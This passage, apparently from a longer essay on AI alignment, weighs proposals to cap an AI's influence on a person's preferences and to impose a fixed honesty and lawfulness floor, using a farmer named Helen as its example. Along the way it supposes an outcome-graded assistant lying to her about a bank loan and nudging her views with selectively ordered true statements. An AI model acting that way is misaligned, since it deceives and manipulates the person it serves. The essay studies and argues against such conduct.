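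*Constructive Alignment* tries to limit an AI's influence numerically. It compares the preferences a person would be expected to have under the AI's policy π with those they would be expected to have under a baseline policy π₀. The influence at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where E is the expected value and d is a measure of distance. The AI must keep Δ(t) below a fixed maximum at every moment, and the total over all moments within a budget. The baseline can vary with the purpose. For educational software, it might be a human tutor.

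Suppose Helen's view of raising cattle is scored from −1 (a terrible wrong) to 1 (entirely good). Her expected score is 0.6 after a year with ordinary farm software and 0.4 after a year with the assistant. The assistant's influence is then 0.2, so a maximum of 0.1 would rule it out, whether it had frightened her with invented stories or answered her questions truthfully. The paper covers the invented stories with a separate rule that the factual errors behind a person's preferences must not be expected to grow.

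The formula compares averages, so it can miss influence. If an assistant is equally likely to leave Helen at 1 or at 0.2, her expected score is 0.6, the same as with the ordinary software. The measured influence is then zero, even though the assistant is certain to move her by 0.4. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome and then averaging would correct this. The cap on Δ(t) is meant to limit how fast people change, but it limits only how far they have moved from the baseline. A cap of 0.1 would allow a shift of 0.09 in one afternoon.

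The choice of baseline would be harder to correct. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline doesn't suit people whose preferences already reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, since protecting their agency may require intervening. Helen's love of cattle farming came from her parents, who never asked whether she wanted to learn it. A designer who treats that upbringing as neutral and the assistant's conversations as interference has taken a position on which influences are legitimate.

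Two of the paper's other proposals depend less on the baseline. The first is that an AI unsure what someone wants should favor actions that preserve their options, including their ability to form new views. The second is that the requirements should become stricter as a system gains influence. An assistant that Helen talks to every day for twenty years needs far more safeguards of this kind than a program that converts acres to hectares.

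### Limits that no later self can remove

*Position* proposes some limits that no one's extrapolated wishes could override. Under this four-part "floor", an AI should aim at competence, which means solving the person's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. It can't lie, however good the result would be, and it can always decline a request if it has no acceptable way to help.

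The paper treats honesty as a limit because lies can improve outcomes. For instance, overstating a treatment's effects can make patients more likely to keep taking it. An AI graded only on results would therefore learn to deceive people for their own good. If Helen's assistant were graded on whether she ended up with the woodland, it might tell her that the bank had refused her loan. The honesty limit rules out this lie, even if Helen would be grateful for it twenty years later.

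A fixed rule against lying protects Helen from an overconfident assistant better than any test of what she would endorse. It is also easier to enforce, since an auditor can compare what the assistant told her with the letter from the bank. But the paper allows an AI some freedom in how it frames, emphasizes and times information, like the freedom an honest doctor has when giving a difficult diagnosis. Over twenty years, an assistant might change Helen's mind using only true statements in a carefully chosen order.

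Yudkowsky objected to fixed principles in 2004. He mocked designers who propose "Four Great Moral Principles" for an AI and never ask what would happen if they had got them wrong. He argued that people have hundreds of drives, so a short list leaves most of what they care about unprotected, and that later generations may outgrow its moral ideas. *Position* can answer part of this objection, because its four requirements are meant to be useful for almost any goal and it leaves most disagreements about values open. It also proposes publishing the list in numbered versions that people could challenge.

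Lawfulness is the hardest of the four to defend as permanent. American law in 1850 required citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery. *Position* mainly aims to stop AI from helping with things like bribery, forged evidence and evasion of legitimate courts, and doesn't require obedience to every statute. But somebody has to decide which courts are legitimate, and a society may judge that better later than it does now.

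Fixed limits also don't settle what Helen's assistant should aim for. The paper treats a question of values as open if no external benchmark makes one side right and an AI can support either side accurately, honestly, competently and lawfully. Whether to farm cattle is probably such a question. An assistant could plan either the herd or the woodland without lying to Helen or breaking the law.

### The neighbor's field

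Suppose Helen's neighbor offers to sell her a field for the larger herd and wants an answer by Friday. The assistant could draw up the purchase and also tell her, once and plainly, why it thinks she may come to see cattle farming differently. It could suggest renting the field for two years with an option to buy. Renting might cost a little more, but it would suit Helen now, while she wants the herd, and later if she comes to want trees instead.

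If the neighbor will only sell, the assistant should help her buy the field. Its prediction is a good reason to raise the question and look for a reversible plan, but a poor reason to overrule her. She can examine and reject its arguments, but she can't question the woman she might become in twenty years. The assistant would also be influencing that woman's views while claiming to act on her behalf.

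If the later Helen is right about cattle, this policy does harm, because thousands of animals may die before she changes her mind. That harm to the animals could be a reason for an AI to refuse to help with the herd, but it would be just as strong a reason if Helen were never going to change. An AI that refuses for that reason should tell her so, and not present the refusal as what she will later want.
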